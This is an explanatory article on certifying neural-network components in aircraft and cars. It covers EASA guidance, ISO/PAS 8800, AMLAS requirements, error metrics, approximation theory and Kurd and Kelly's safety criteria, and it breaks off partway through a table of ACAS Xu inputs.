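In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) draws the boundary around an "AI/ML constituent", a group of hardware and software items of which at least one contains a trained model. Conventional items in the group follow existing standards, while the model follows "learning assurance", EASA's counterpart to the development assurance that aviation requires for traditional software.

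EASA uses "operational domain" for the whole system and reserves "operational design domain" for the constituent, although car makers commonly use the second term for the whole vehicle. The two domains need different descriptions. For a car, the system's domain might include moderate rain and speeds up to 50 kilometres per hour. In that rain, the detector receives images with lower contrast and drops on the lens, so its domain has to cover ranges of brightness, blur and sign size in pixels. Road grip affects the car's stopping distance but hardly changes the image, while a dirty lens mainly affects the detector.

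Someone has to show that the constituent's domain covers every condition that can arise in the system's domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* identifies a gap here in EASA's framework, which offers only limited guidance on turning operational assumptions about the system into material for learning assurance. If the constituent's domain omits low sun on a wet road, the developers may collect all the data it specifies and still have no images of that condition.

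EASA arranges the work in a W shape instead of the usual V. On the first way down, engineers start with the constituent's requirements, then manage the data, plan the learning process and train the model. They verify the trained model on the way up to the middle of the W. On the second way down, they implement the model by converting it into the form that will run on the aircraft's hardware. On the final way up, they verify the converted model, check the data and the learning process again, and test the constituent against its requirements. The W has a second low point because conversion can damage the behaviour created in training.

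The training data are not carried on the aircraft, but they belong in this branch of the argument. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process that produced it. Under a related EASA principle, an AI-based tool needs qualification, a formal demonstration that it is trustworthy, if people rely on its output unchecked in safety-related work, but may not need it if they fully and independently verify the output. By this reasoning, a program that labels training images automatically could need its own evidence.

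### Aviation rules and standards in December 2026

The concept paper is not binding. It gives applicants early notice of what EASA may expect, and the agency can refer to it in an individual certification project. EASA is preparing binding rules. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, its outline of that rulemaking task, names the 2024 concept paper as the basis for them.

EASA published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. According to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), the proposal covers data-driven systems and provides guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It applies to systems that assist people or work with them, which EASA calls Levels 1 and 2. It does not apply to networks that act with little or no human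 intervention, which belong to Level 3, "advanced automation".

Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that, as of September, EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, which will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, was also still to come. The *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (EASA, 2026) had scheduled further steps in the same rulemaking task for the first and last quarters of the year. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds Level 3, as well as reinforcement learning (training by reward) and symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules and facts).

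The industry standard is also unfinished. SAE and EUROCAE's joint group, which listed the gaps in existing standards in a 2021 statement of concerns, is writing a single document, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It covers the development and assurance of aeronautical systems that use machine learning, and it too takes the machine learning constituent as its unit. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* web page still listed ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The group plans to publish supporting information, use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning by 30 June 2027. For now, a company certifying a neural network has a draft standard and non-binding guidance, and must agree the details with the authority for each project.

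### Road vehicles and freedom from interference

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which extends two earlier car safety standards to AI. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a crashed program or a broken chip. ISO 21448 covers functions that work as built but are not good enough for the situation, such as a camera system dazzled by the sun. ISO/PAS 8800 uses the term "output insufficiency" for a wrong result from an AI element that has no fault in the ordinary sense. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO must later replace, convert or withdraw.

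A separate branch for the network also depends on freedom from interference, an older idea in ISO 26262. Two parts of a system have it if a failure in one cannot spread to the other and break a safety requirement. This matters when the detector and the braking software share a computer, because without it engineers would have to consider every possible fault in the detector when they argue that the braking software is safe. ISO 26262 groups the ways software can interfere into memory, timing and the exchange of information.

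Because of an error, the inference code could write a result past the end of its memory and overwrite the braking program's speed limit. Hardware memory protection can prevent this by blocking writes outside a program's assigned area. The network's memory must be protected too, because another program could corrupt the weights and invalidate earlier test results.

Timing interference occurs when the detector uses processor time that the braking software needs. Many networks perform the same number of operations for every image, so their running time is fairly predictable, but the code that merges overlapping boxes may take longer when there are many boxes, as on a street full of signs. Engineers can give each program a fixed time limit and use a timer to stop any program that exceeds it. Programs with separate time slots can still slow each other down if they compete for the same memory connection,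 so engineers also have to measure running times with everything active.

Messages between the detector and the object database can disappear, repeat, arrive late or in the wrong order, or change on the way. Sequence numbers, time stamps and checksums let the receiving program detect these problems. A late message is dangerous even if its content was correct when the detector sent it. At 20 metres per second, a position that is half a second old is wrong by 10 metres.

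These measures do not prevent the detector from missing a stop sign and sending a well-formed, punctual message that omits it. The receiving program will accept that message. Freedom from interference lets engineers make separate arguments about the two parts, but the braking function still depends on the network's output. The requirements on that output have to control this dependence.

### From the car's requirements to the network's

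AMLAS, Paterson and colleagues' method, has six stages:

1. Define the scope of the safety argument.
2. Derive requirements for the machine learning model.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify it on inputs that the developers kept out of training.
6. Deploy it in the complete system.

The stages run alongside development, and developers return to earlier stages when a later one reveals a problem. If verification shows that the detector fails in fog, they may have to revise the requirements from stage 2 and collect more data in stage 3.

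Stage 1 starts from the hazard analysis of the whole car. The analysts describe the component, the system around it and the environment, and then allocate safety requirements to the component. At this point, the requirements must not depend on any learning technique or measure. They would be the same if a programmer wrote the detector by hand. For the stop-sign detector, this stage yields the three requirements already described:

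- **SR1:** detection of any stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames.
- **SR2:** a false detection probability below 1% per frame.
- **SR3:** location to within 1.2 metres.

Stage 2 translates these into requirements that a machine learning developer can use. Under AMLAS, they must include at least one requirement for performance and one for robustness, which means still performing well when the inputs differ somewhat from the training data. In the example, the performance requirement, MLR1, is a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. The robustness requirement, MLR2, is that MLR1 also holds across the weather, light and sign conditions in the description of the car's surroundings.

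The safety argument then contains two claims. The first is that the model meets MLR1 and MLR2, and the later stages supply evidence for it. The second is that MLR1 and MLR2 are a valid development of SR1 to SR3. If the second claim is false, even perfect evidence for the first does not show that the car is safe. Paterson and colleagues describe two common ways to support the second claim. Domain experts can review the requirements, or developers can simulate a car whose detector meets them and observe what happens.

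### Missed frames and missed signs

The 95% in SR1 applies to individual frames, but the hazard is missing a sign altogether. A car approaching at 20 metres per second with a camera that takes 30 frames per second captures 120 frames of the sign in the last 80 metres. If the detector missed each frame independently with a probability of 5%, the chance of missing all of the first ten would be $0.05^{10}$, or about one in ten trillion, so the car would almost never miss a sign.

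At the other extreme, the detector misses the same 5% of signs in every frame, perhaps because they are faded or overgrown, and always finds the rest. If each sign appears in the same number of frames, SR1 still holds on average.

Most detectors will fall between these cases. Let $q$ be the probability that the detector misses a frame of a particular sign, with a different value for each sign. If frames of the same sign are otherwise independent, the chance of missing $n$ frames in a row is the average of $q^n$ over all signs:

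$$0.05^n \;\le\; E[q^n] \;\le\; 0.05 \qquad \text{when } E[q] = 0.05$$

For ten frames, the upper end of this range is about 500 billion times the lower end. An analyst cannot determine from the 95% figure where in the range a detector lies.

An average over frames can hide even more missed signs if some signs are in view for less time. For example, a test might include 90 signs in slow traffic, with 200 frames each, and ten on fast roads, with 90 frames each. A detector that misses all ten fast-road signs fails in 900 of 18,900 frames. It detects the sign in 95.2% of frames but misses 10% of the signs, the ones the car passes at the highest speed. Trials with the complete vehicle can produce this effect by themselves, because the car slows down for signs it detects and so takes more pictures of them than of signs it misses.

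The words "any stop sign" allow SR1 to be applied to each sign separately, which rules out the faded signs. But then the tests have to report results for each sign, and the requirement should also limit how many frames in a row the detector may miss.

SR2 has a similar problem. At 30 frames per second, a false detection in 1% of frames would mean 1,080 of them per hour. The car would be undrivable if it braked for each one, so SR2 makes sense only if the conventional software waits for several detections. If it waits for five in a row and the errors are independent, false braking will occur about once in 90,000 hours. But the errors may not be independent, since an advertising board with a picture of a stop sign may cause a false detection in every frame. The requirements of the decision component have to specify the five detections, and the safety analysts have to check that the wait still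 leaves enough room to stop.

### What an average precision score can hide

Mean average precision combines several properties in one number. A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the labelled box sufficiently. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover. Precision is the proportion of reported boxes that are correct. Recall is the proportion of real signs that the detector finds. Developers vary the confidence threshold, plot precision $p$ against recall $r$, and calculate the area under the curve:

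$$AP = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr$$

"Mean" refers to an average over several kinds of object, and often over several overlap limits. With only stop signs and one overlap limit, the score is $AP$.

A detector that never finds 10% of the signs in the test images, but finds the rest with no false detections, has an $AP$ of exactly 0.90. It passes MLR1 but fails SR1. Another detector finds every sign, but one in ten of its boxes is false at every threshold, so its $AP$ is also 0.90. On a test set of 900 images with one sign each and 900 with none, it produces 900 correct boxes and 100 false ones. If each false box falls in a different empty image, the false detection rate on the empty images is 11%, far above SR2's limit.

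The score also depends on the mix of images in the test set. Suppose that on the road only one frame in 100 contains a stop sign. In 100,000 frames, a detector at the limits of SR1 and SR2 finds 950 of the 1,000 signs and makes 990 false detections, so its precision at that threshold is only 49%. On a test set in which half the images contained signs, the same detector would have a precision of about 99%. A limit of 0.90 therefore has no fixed meaning for safety until someone specifies the mix of images.

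Location is harder still, because SR3 is in metres and IoU compares areas in an image. IoU works quite well for sideways errors. If the box is the right size, an IoU of 0.5 for a sign 0.75 metres wide corresponds to an error of only 0.25 metres at any distance. IoU works less well for errors along the road if the software estimates distance from the size of the box. A box with 71% of the correct width and height still has an IoU of 0.5, a common limit for a correct detection, but the software would place a sign 80 metres away at 113 metres. To keep the error within 1.2 metres, the IoU would have to be about 0.97, and the width of the box would have to be right to within a quarter of a pixel.

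A single camera is unlikely to achieve this. The car could take the sign's position from a map or combine the camera with another sensor, or the 1.2 metres could apply only to sideways errors and to signs that are close. Each option moves part of SR3 outside the network component or changes the requirement.

Paterson and colleagues write that a single value can rarely define safe performance, and that developers must show that their threshold satisfies SR1 to SR3, so they do not claim that 0.90 is sufficient by itself. For location, they propose calculating distances from the development images and showing that an IoU that violates the precision requirement, MLR1, also violates SR3. As worded, this check would show only that MLR1 is no stricter than necessary, whereas the safety case needs evidence that every result that violates SR3 also violates MLR1.

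Keeping the requirements separate would be more direct. Developers could set limits on the proportion of signs that the detector finds in time, on false detections per hour and on position error at several distances, all at the confidence threshold that the car will use. They could still use average precision to compare candidate networks during training. MLR2 needs a similar clarification, since a good average over all weather conditions can hide the fact that a detector hardly works in thick fog. A simulation can test the translation only if its simulated detector makes consecutive errors in a realistic pattern, because almost any detector that meets MLR1 will look safe if its errors are independent.

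### Tracing requirements for a lane detector

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explicitly addresses runs of errors. Hawkins, Paterson and Habli, who co-wrote it, also developed AMLAS. The case study concerns a car that keeps itself in the centre of a US highway lane at 31 metres per second. A neural network finds the lane markings in camera images, a conventional tracker estimates the car's position between them, and a controller steers.

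The top requirement is that the car stays within its safe area with a failure probability below $10^{-8}$ per hour. From this, the analysts derive a requirement for the perception system, which is made up of the network and the tracker. The error in the car's estimated sideways position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. When the network finds no markings, the tracker may extrapolate from earlier detections for up to 0.94 seconds, and a related requirement allows fewer than 94 consecutive frames without a detection. These figures imply about 100 frames per second, so 143 frames last around 1.4 seconds, during which the car travels 44 metres.

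Shahbeigi and colleagues distinguish requirements on the component from requirements on the model inside it. They write component requirements using a template with fields for the context, the quantity to measure, its limit, the number of frames, the probability of failure and the confidence in the claim. A conventional requirement might be only that the detector shall output lane positions when markings are visible, without specifying how accurate the positions must be or how long they may be wrong.

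The analysts then derive a per-frame accuracy for the model. They limit the probability of 143 consecutive failures to $6 \times 10^{-10}$ and assume that failures become more likely as a run continues, by a factor of 1.05 per frame. They conclude that the failure rate must stay below 0.027, which means an accuracy of at least 0.973. One can reproduce this figure by multiplying the failure probabilities of all 143 frames:

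$$\prod_{i=0}^{142} p \cdot 1.05^{\,i} < 6\times10^{-10} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p < 0.027$$

However, with $p = 0.027$, the factors exceed 1 from about the middle of the run, so they are no longer probabilities. The required accuracy changes drastically with the assumption about how errors cluster:

| Assumption about the 143 frames | Required accuracy per frame |
|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 0.14 |
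| Growth by 1.05 per frame, with probabilities capped at 1 | 0.76 |
| Growth by 1.05 per frame, without a cap | 0.973 |
| One error always persists for the whole run | 0.9999999994 |

The factor of 1.05 therefore matters far more than the limit of $6 \times 10^{-10}$, but the case study includes no measurements to support that factor. The analysts arrive at a maximum rate of 0.798 for frames without a detection. This matches a calculation that assumes frames are independent, since $0.798^{94}$ is about $6 \times 10^{-10}$. But worn paint or a dirty lens would affect many frames in a row, so independence is a poor assumption here too.

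Shahbeigi and colleagues calculate an accuracy requirement of 0.973 but set the final requirement at 0.889, which allows the network about four times as many errors. They explain that they balanced the calculated figure against protective features of the design and the results of offline validation, but they give no calculation for this step. A reader can therefore trace 0.889 back to the highway hazard but cannot check whether it is strict enough. Their limits of 0.910 for recall and 0.995 for precision still use the original error rate of 0.027. The location requirement limits the average squared error to 0.66 metres, but squared error is measured in square metres, and a limit on the average does not prevent a long run of large errors.

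Shahbeigi and colleagues keep their case study short and leave the full derivations to later work. It improves on the stop-sign example mainly by limiting consecutive errors and recording a justification for each link, so that other engineers can find and dispute the weak ones. AMLAS derives performance and robustness requirements separately, whereas Shahbeigi and colleagues address robustness by dividing the operational design domain into smaller "partial operational domains", such as a highway in sunshine and the same highway in rain. They attach the performance requirements to each partial domain and add more domains until together they cover every condition that affects the network. Checking each domain separately could reveal failures in rain that an average over all weather would hide.

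None of these probabilities describes systematic failures. If a certain pattern of road repairs always misleads the network, the failure probability is 1 on any stretch of road with that pattern, however rare the pattern is elsewhere. Shahbeigi and colleagues require developers to eliminate such failures before release. If validation reveals a reproducible failure, the earlier assumptions no longer hold, and the developers must repeat the safety process.

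## What does it mean to argue that a network approximates a function?

The requirements on a neural network component limit how wrong its output may be. Engineers measure this error against a reference function, the input-output mapping that the network should reproduce. Sometimes they have this function as a formula or a table, but for a task like finding stop signs they have only examples of it. The claim in the safety argument has four parts: the reference function $f$, the function $h$ that the trained network computes, a domain $D$ of inputs for which the claim holds, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ for the difference between $h$ and $f$. The claim is much stronger if the tolerance applies to every input in $D$ than if it applies only to the average difference.

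### Average error and worst-case error

A claim about average error needs a probability distribution $P$, which describes how often each input occurs:

$$E_{x\sim P}\,|h(x)-f(x)| \le \varepsilon$$

A claim about worst-case error covers every input in the domain, however rare:

$$\sup_{x\in D}\,|h(x)-f(x)| \le \varepsilon$$

Training usually reduces the average error, so a network can have a small average error but a large maximum error. *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) describes a network trained on 1,000 values of a wavy function of one variable. Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest was 0.19, about 68 times as much. The paper also describes thousands of experiments in which one network learned to imitate another. Large errors arose where the imitated function had narrow spikes that fell between the training samples.

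Collecting more samples is of limited help. Suppose $f$ has six inputs and developers divide the range of each into ten parts, making a million cells. With fewer than a million samples, at least one cell is empty, and $f$ might have a bump there. The training data would be the same with or without the bump, so the training algorithm would produce the same $h$. In at least one of the two cases, $h$ must be wrong by at least half the bump's height.

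Berner and colleagues use this argument to derive a minimum number of samples needed to learn any function that a ReLU network of a given design can compute. (ReLU is a common type of unit that outputs zero for negative values and leaves positive values unchanged.) With 15 inputs, seven layers and weights no larger than 2, guaranteeing an error below about 0.001 everywhere would take more samples than there are atoms in the universe. Choosing the sample points cleverly does not avoid the problem. However, the result concerns the hardest function of this kind, and it is still unknown whether typical ones need nearly as many samples.

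It also assumes that developers know nothing more about $f$. Often they know how fast it can change, which is the kind of assumption behind *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025). If moving the input by a distance $r$ changes $f$ by at most $\rho_f r$ and $h$ by at most $\rho_h r$, and the error at a tested input is $e$, then the error at any input within $r$ of it is at most

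$$e + (\rho_f + \rho_h)\,r$$

Developers can use this to turn test results into a worst-case claim if they can justify $\rho_f$ and place the tests close enough together. With many inputs, spacing the tests that closely again takes an enormous number of them.

The safety requirement determines which measure matters. If a single bad output can cause an accident, the claim has to cover the worst case. In electricity grids, for instance, even small errors can push voltages or currents past their limits, according to *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025). If the requirement allows a certain failure rate, developers need the probability that the error exceeds the tolerance. The average error puts only a loose limit on this probability:

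$$P\big(|h(x)-f(x)| \ge t\big) \le \frac{E\,|h(x)-f(x)|}{t}$$

An average error of 0.0028 guarantees only that at most 2.8% of inputs have an error of 0.1 or more. To lower this limit to one in a million, the average error would have to be 0.0000001.

Failure probabilities also depend on $P$. If a detector fails only in fog, and fog is ten times as common where the car is sold as in the test data, the failure rate will be ten times as high, although the network is the same. Worst-case error over a fixed domain does not depend on $P$, but it is much harder to establish because random tests tend to miss the worst case. *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* (2026) studied variation from manufacturing tolerances, rather than inputs, in simulated hardware that performs a network's calculations with waves. A deliberate search found worse devices within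 the specification than random sampling did.

### What the universal approximation theorem guarantees

Developers may be tempted to support the claim with a well-known piece of mathematics, the universal approximation theorem. Ismailov (2024), in *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature*, states it for networks with one hidden layer, meaning one layer between input and output. Take any continuous function $f$ on a closed and bounded set $K$, such as all speeds from 0 to 30 metres per second, and any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$. Then some such network computes a function $g$ that differs from $f$ by less than $\varepsilon$ at every point of $K$. If the network has $n$ units, $g$ has the form

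$$g(x)=u_1\,\sigma(v_1\cdot x+t_1)+\dots+u_n\,\sigma(v_n\cdot x+t_n)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the activation function that every unit applies. The network's weights are $u$, $v$ and $t$, where $t$ sets each unit's threshold. The theorem holds for every continuous activation function that is not a polynomial.

It is easy to see why such a network exists when the function has one input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) builds a staircase that follows the curve, using one unit for each step. For a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the braking distance from speed $v$ is $f(v) = v^2/10$ metres, which reaches 90 metres at 30 metres per second. Up to that speed, each extra metre per second adds at most 6 metres to the distance, so 360 steps, each one-twelfth of a metre per second wide, keep the error within half a metre.

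Six inputs with the same spacing would give about two quadrillion cells. Smaller constructions exist, but the size estimates for general functions in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) still grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Zhao also presents Barron's theorem, which avoids this growth for functions with a suitable frequency structure. For these functions, the average squared error with $k$ units falls in proportion to $1/k$, but this does not rule out a large error at some input.

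The universal approximation theorem doesn't give the number of units or a way to find the weights, as *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) emphasises. It also doesn't cover inputs outside $K$. Its main weakness in a safety case is that it only concerns what some network could do, so it holds whether the network in the car has well-trained weights or random ones. An author could cite it to justify choosing a neural network for the task, but not as evidence that the one in the car performs the task.

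Ismailov shows that $3d+2$ units in two hidden layers can approximate any continuous function of $d$ inputs to any accuracy if the activation function is suitable. Many papers therefore misquote the theorem when they state that high accuracy necessarily requires many units. In Ismailov's construction, the graph of a single activation function contains many approximating curves, one after another, and a unit's threshold selects the right one. This would be impractical for a flight controller, but it means that the number of units alone does not measure how well a network can approximate.

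### Errors from capacity, data and training

When a trained network is not accurate enough, the cause may be its design, its data or its training. Let $R(g)$ be the average loss of a function $g$ over the inputs that occur in use. Let $h^*$ be the best function that a network of this design can compute, and $\hat h$ the one that fits the training examples best. The excess loss of the trained network $h$ then splits into three parts:

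$$R(h)-R(f)=\underbrace{R(h^*)-R(f)}_{\text{capacity}}+\underbrace{R(\hat h)-R(h^*)}_{\text{limited data}}+\underbrace{R(h)-R(\hat h)}_{\text{imperfect training}}$$

*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) uses a similar split into approximation, statistical and optimisation error. In a safety case, "capacity error" is a clearer name for the first, because engineers also use "approximation error" for the whole difference between $h$ and $f$.

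A network that does well on its training examples but badly on others probably needs more or better data. One that does badly even on the training examples may be too small, or the training may have stopped at poor weights. Developers can try to distinguish these two causes by retraining the same design from different starting weights and by training a larger network.

The remedies can conflict. According to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), adding weights reduces the capacity error but increases the bound on the error from limited data. However, *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe, 2021) describes such bounds as very pessimistic and notes that developers commonly train networks with far fewer examples than the theory requires.

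All three parts of the formula are averages, so reducing them may leave the worst case almost unchanged. Some researchers therefore include the worst case in training. The training loss in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) adds a small multiple of the largest error in each batch to the mean error. A separate verification step must then confirm that the network stays within the tolerance of $f$. *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds* (2026) searches for the input with the largest error. Its guarantee holds only if the search finds the true maximum, which limits the method mostly to small problems. Searching for the largest error also requires a way to calculate $f$ at any input, which nobody has for stop signs.

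### Why a continuous network cannot follow a jump

If the reference function $f$ has a jump, no improvement in capacity, data or training can bring the worst-case error of a continuous network below a certain value. Suppose a car has to steer around an obstacle. If the obstacle is to the left of the car's centre line, $f$ gives a steering angle of 10 degrees to the right, and otherwise it gives 10 degrees to the left. The value of $f$ jumps by $J = 20$ degrees where the obstacle crosses the centre line.

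A finite ReLU network always computes a continuous function, as Zhao explains. If two obstacle positions lie very close together on either side of the centre line, the network's two outputs must be almost equal. But one should be 10 degrees right and the other 10 degrees left. Let $a$ and $b$ be the correct values just before and just after the jump, and let $c$ be the network's output at the jump. Then

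$$|c-a|+|c-b|\ \ge\ |a-b| = J$$

so at least one of the two distances is $J/2$ or more. The worst-case error is therefore at least 10 degrees.

The average error can still be tiny. Suppose $h$ equals $f$ except when the obstacle is within 5 millimetres of the centre line, where $h$ changes linearly from 10 degrees right to 10 degrees left. If all positions up to 2 metres either side are equally likely, the average error is 0.0125 degrees. Making the transition ten times narrower reduces the average error tenfold, but the largest error is still 10 degrees. This happens when the obstacle is exactly on the centre line, and the network steers straight into it.

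The value halfway between two good answers is not always dangerous. If $f$ jumped from light to firm braking, moderate braking near the jump might be fine. Engineers need the hazard analysis to determine whether the intermediate values are dangerous in their case. Even if the transition is so narrow that it falls between two readings the sensor can produce, a slight flicker in the sensor could make the car alternate between left and right.

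A better solution is for the network to produce one score for "left" and one for "right", with conventional code choosing the higher. The combined output can then jump, though probably not in exactly the right place. If it jumps 3 millimetres too late, the error in that strip is the full 20 degrees, but the car can pass an obstacle that close to the middle on either side. The claim should then exclude a narrow band around the jump from the comparison with $f$, and the safety case should show separately that both outputs are safe there. Aircraft collision-avoidance tables raise the same problem, because their advice can switch abruptly from one manoeuvre to another.

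### Safety criteria for neural networks

An early model for this kind of argument came in 2003 from Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*. They drew it in GSN, with the top goal that the network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function in a safety-critical context. Four sub-goals support it:

| Goal | Claim | In the steering example |
|---|---|---|
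| G2 | The input-output mapping is right | The network steers clear of the obstacle wherever it is |
| G3 | Observable behaviour is predictable and repeatable | Further learning does not spoil a good response |
| G4 | The network tolerates faults in its inputs | A nonsensical position from a broken sensor does no harm |
| G5 | The network does not create hazardous outputs | It never commands a turn sharp enough to roll the car over |

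For G4, a fault is any input outside the specified set. Kurd and Kelly treat this goal as optional, since it depends on the application. G5 concerns only the output and has to hold even when the input is corrupt. Developers can support it with a simple limiter designed without knowledge of the network. But any such limiter would allow steering straight ahead, so meeting G5 does not prevent the collision with the obstacle, which G2 is meant to prevent.

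In 2003, G2 required the network's functions to be "correctly mapped", judged against the target function. The journal version, *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems* (Kurd, Kelly and Austin, 2007), replaced "correctly" with "safely", which it explains as controlling the hazards associated with the mapping. The new word better suits a network that matches only part of the target function, which the 2003 version already allowed. Without a complete specification, developers may be unable to show that a network reproduces the whole function.

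If $S(x)$ is the set of outputs that are not hazardous for the input $x$, a safe mapping requires

$$h(x)\in S(x)\quad\text{for all } x\in D$$

and $h$ need not be close to $f$. Suppose the lane to the left is free and the network always steers left, far enough to clear the obstacle. For half of the positions, its output differs from that of $f$ by at least 20 degrees, yet the car never hits anything. By contrast, the network with an average error of 0.0125 degrees hits the obstacle in the middle.

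Often only errors in one direction are dangerous. A car may crash if it underestimates its braking distance, but overestimating it only makes the car brake early. Gauffriau and colleagues train a network $h$ to approximate a function $f$ with a mathematical guarantee that $h(x)\ge f(x)$ throughout the domain. They assume that $f$ never decreases when an input increases, and they give the network non-negative weights and suitable activation functions so that its output never decreases either. Then they divide the domain into boxes and require the network's output at the lowest corner of each box to be at least the value of $f$ at the highest corner.

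In the braking example, one box might contain speeds from 20 to 21 metres per second. The true braking distance at 21 is 44.1 metres, so the network must output at least 44.1 metres at 20. Because its output never decreases as speed increases, it is at least 44.1 metres for every speed in the box, and the true distance is never more than 44.1 metres. The network therefore overestimates the distance at 20 metres per second by at least 4.1 metres. Smaller boxes reduce this overestimate, but the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

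A network that always output "90 metres" would also be safe over this range of speeds, but the car would brake far too early. Developers therefore need a requirement for useful performance alongside the safe mapping. Errors in the hazard analysis can also make $S(x)$ itself wrong.

### A network made of readable rules

Kurd and Kelly did not believe that testing a network with chosen inputs could establish G2, because it leaves the network a black box. They wanted a white-box argument, which derives the network's behaviour from internal parts that people can interpret. Ordinary networks spread their behaviour over all their weights, so Kurd and Kelly set out to build a different kind of network.

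The result was the "safety critical artificial neural network", or SCANN, which Kurd and Kelly (2007), in *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*, designed for approximating non-linear functions. It is a hybrid, a neural network whose contents people can also read as fuzzy rules. A fuzzy rule can apply partly. For example, one rule might set the fuel flow to 80% at medium engine speed, and another might set it to 60% at high speed. If the present speed counts as 0.7 medium and 0.3 high, the output is $0.7\times 80 + 0.3\times 60 = 74\%$. Many fuzzy systems compute such a weighted average, where $y_i$ is the output of rule $i$ and $\mu_i(x)$ is the degree to which the rule applies:

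$$h(x)=\frac{\sum_i \mu_i(x)\,y_i}{\sum_i \mu_i(x)}$$

An average cannot lie outside the range of the values that go into it. If every rule sets a fuel flow between 60% and 80%, no input can produce 95%, and engineers can establish this by reading the rules, without running any tests.

In the development process that Kurd, Kelly and Austin describe, experts write down the rules they know, even if these are incomplete or partly wrong. An algorithm turns the rules into a network, and training refines the rules and adds new ones. Engineers then extract the rules, examine how each could contribute to a hazard, and correct the rules or train the network again. After that, the network may adjust its rules only within fixed limits, and it could also do so in service.

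In *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd and Kelly (2005) tried the approach on a simulated jet engine, where the network could adapt as the engine wore out. A major hazard is surge, a violent pulsation of the airflow that can cut thrust or destroy the engine. Controllers keep a safety margin from surge by adjusting the fuel flow, the compressor inlet vanes and the exhaust nozzle. A sudden change in a controller's output is itself a hazard, so part of the safety argument is that the network's output has no jumps, unlike the steering function, which needed one.

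The later paper by Kurd, Kelly and colleagues, *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control*, acknowledges that safety engineers found it impractical to work out the bounds for controllers with several inputs. With three levels for each input, for example, six inputs have 729 combinations. Engineers also cannot analyse the controllers separately, because they affect the same engine.

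Even good bounds can become invalid. In normal flight, the example engine keeps a surge margin of 6.6%, but a pilot avoiding an imminent collision may need so much thrust that a 1% margin is the lesser risk. A controller with fixed bounds would limit the thrust. Kurd and colleagues propose a system that revises the safety objectives in flight, but much of its assurance remained to be worked out.

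### White-box arguments for deep networks

Deep networks, which have many layers, have made it much harder to meet the demand for readable internals. People can understand a rule about engine speed, but not rules about the millions of numbers in a camera image. Hessami and Sutherland (2019) reported in *Potential Methods to Enhance Safety within Neural Network Based Systems* that engineers then considered it impossible to prove neural networks acceptably safe in applications such as autonomous vehicles. One of the main obstacles was showing how a network reaches a given conclusion.

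Safety engineers have mostly responded by changing the argument. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) set out a GSN safety case for such systems, and AMLAS supplies patterns that developers fill with evidence from each stage of their work. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) builds on such patterns for an object detector and calculates how much confidence the evidence gives in the claims. None of these methods requires explaining what individual weights do. By the 2003 standard, G2 would remain unproved for an image detector whose evidence comes only from its development process and tests.

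White-box analysis is still used in another form, because software can calculate with weights that people cannot interpret. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* represents each ReLU unit with a binary variable and linear constraints. A solver then finds the worst violation of an operating limit over the whole range of inputs. This does not explain what any weight means, but for a small network the result can be stronger than anything an engineer could conclude from reading rules.

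Large networks need so many of these variables that the calculation often becomes intractable. Faster methods that only estimate the range of possible outputs can give bounds too loose to be useful. In *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error*, the certified bound was tight for small ranges of device variation but worthless for the full range. In image recognition, a solver also cannot compare $h$ with the reference function, because nobody can write that function down. For a stop-sign detector, the solver could at most check properties that engineers can express mathematically, for instance that a slight change in brightness never makes the detector miss a sign it would otherwise detect.

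## How is the argument made when the correct function is already known?

When developers train a network only to save memory, the reference function may be a complete table of correct outputs. They can then check the network against this table entry by entry instead of estimating its errors from a sample. A much-studied example is ACAS Xu, which advises uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It belongs to the ACAS X family, whose development the US Federal Aviation Administration has led.

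### The ACAS Xu tables

Once a second, ACAS Xu chooses one of five advisories for the aircraft that carries it, the "ownship". They are clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3 degrees. The choice depends on seven inputs. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, give the number of values that the tables contain for each:

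| Input | Symbol | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the other aircraft, the "intruder" | $\rho$ | 41 |
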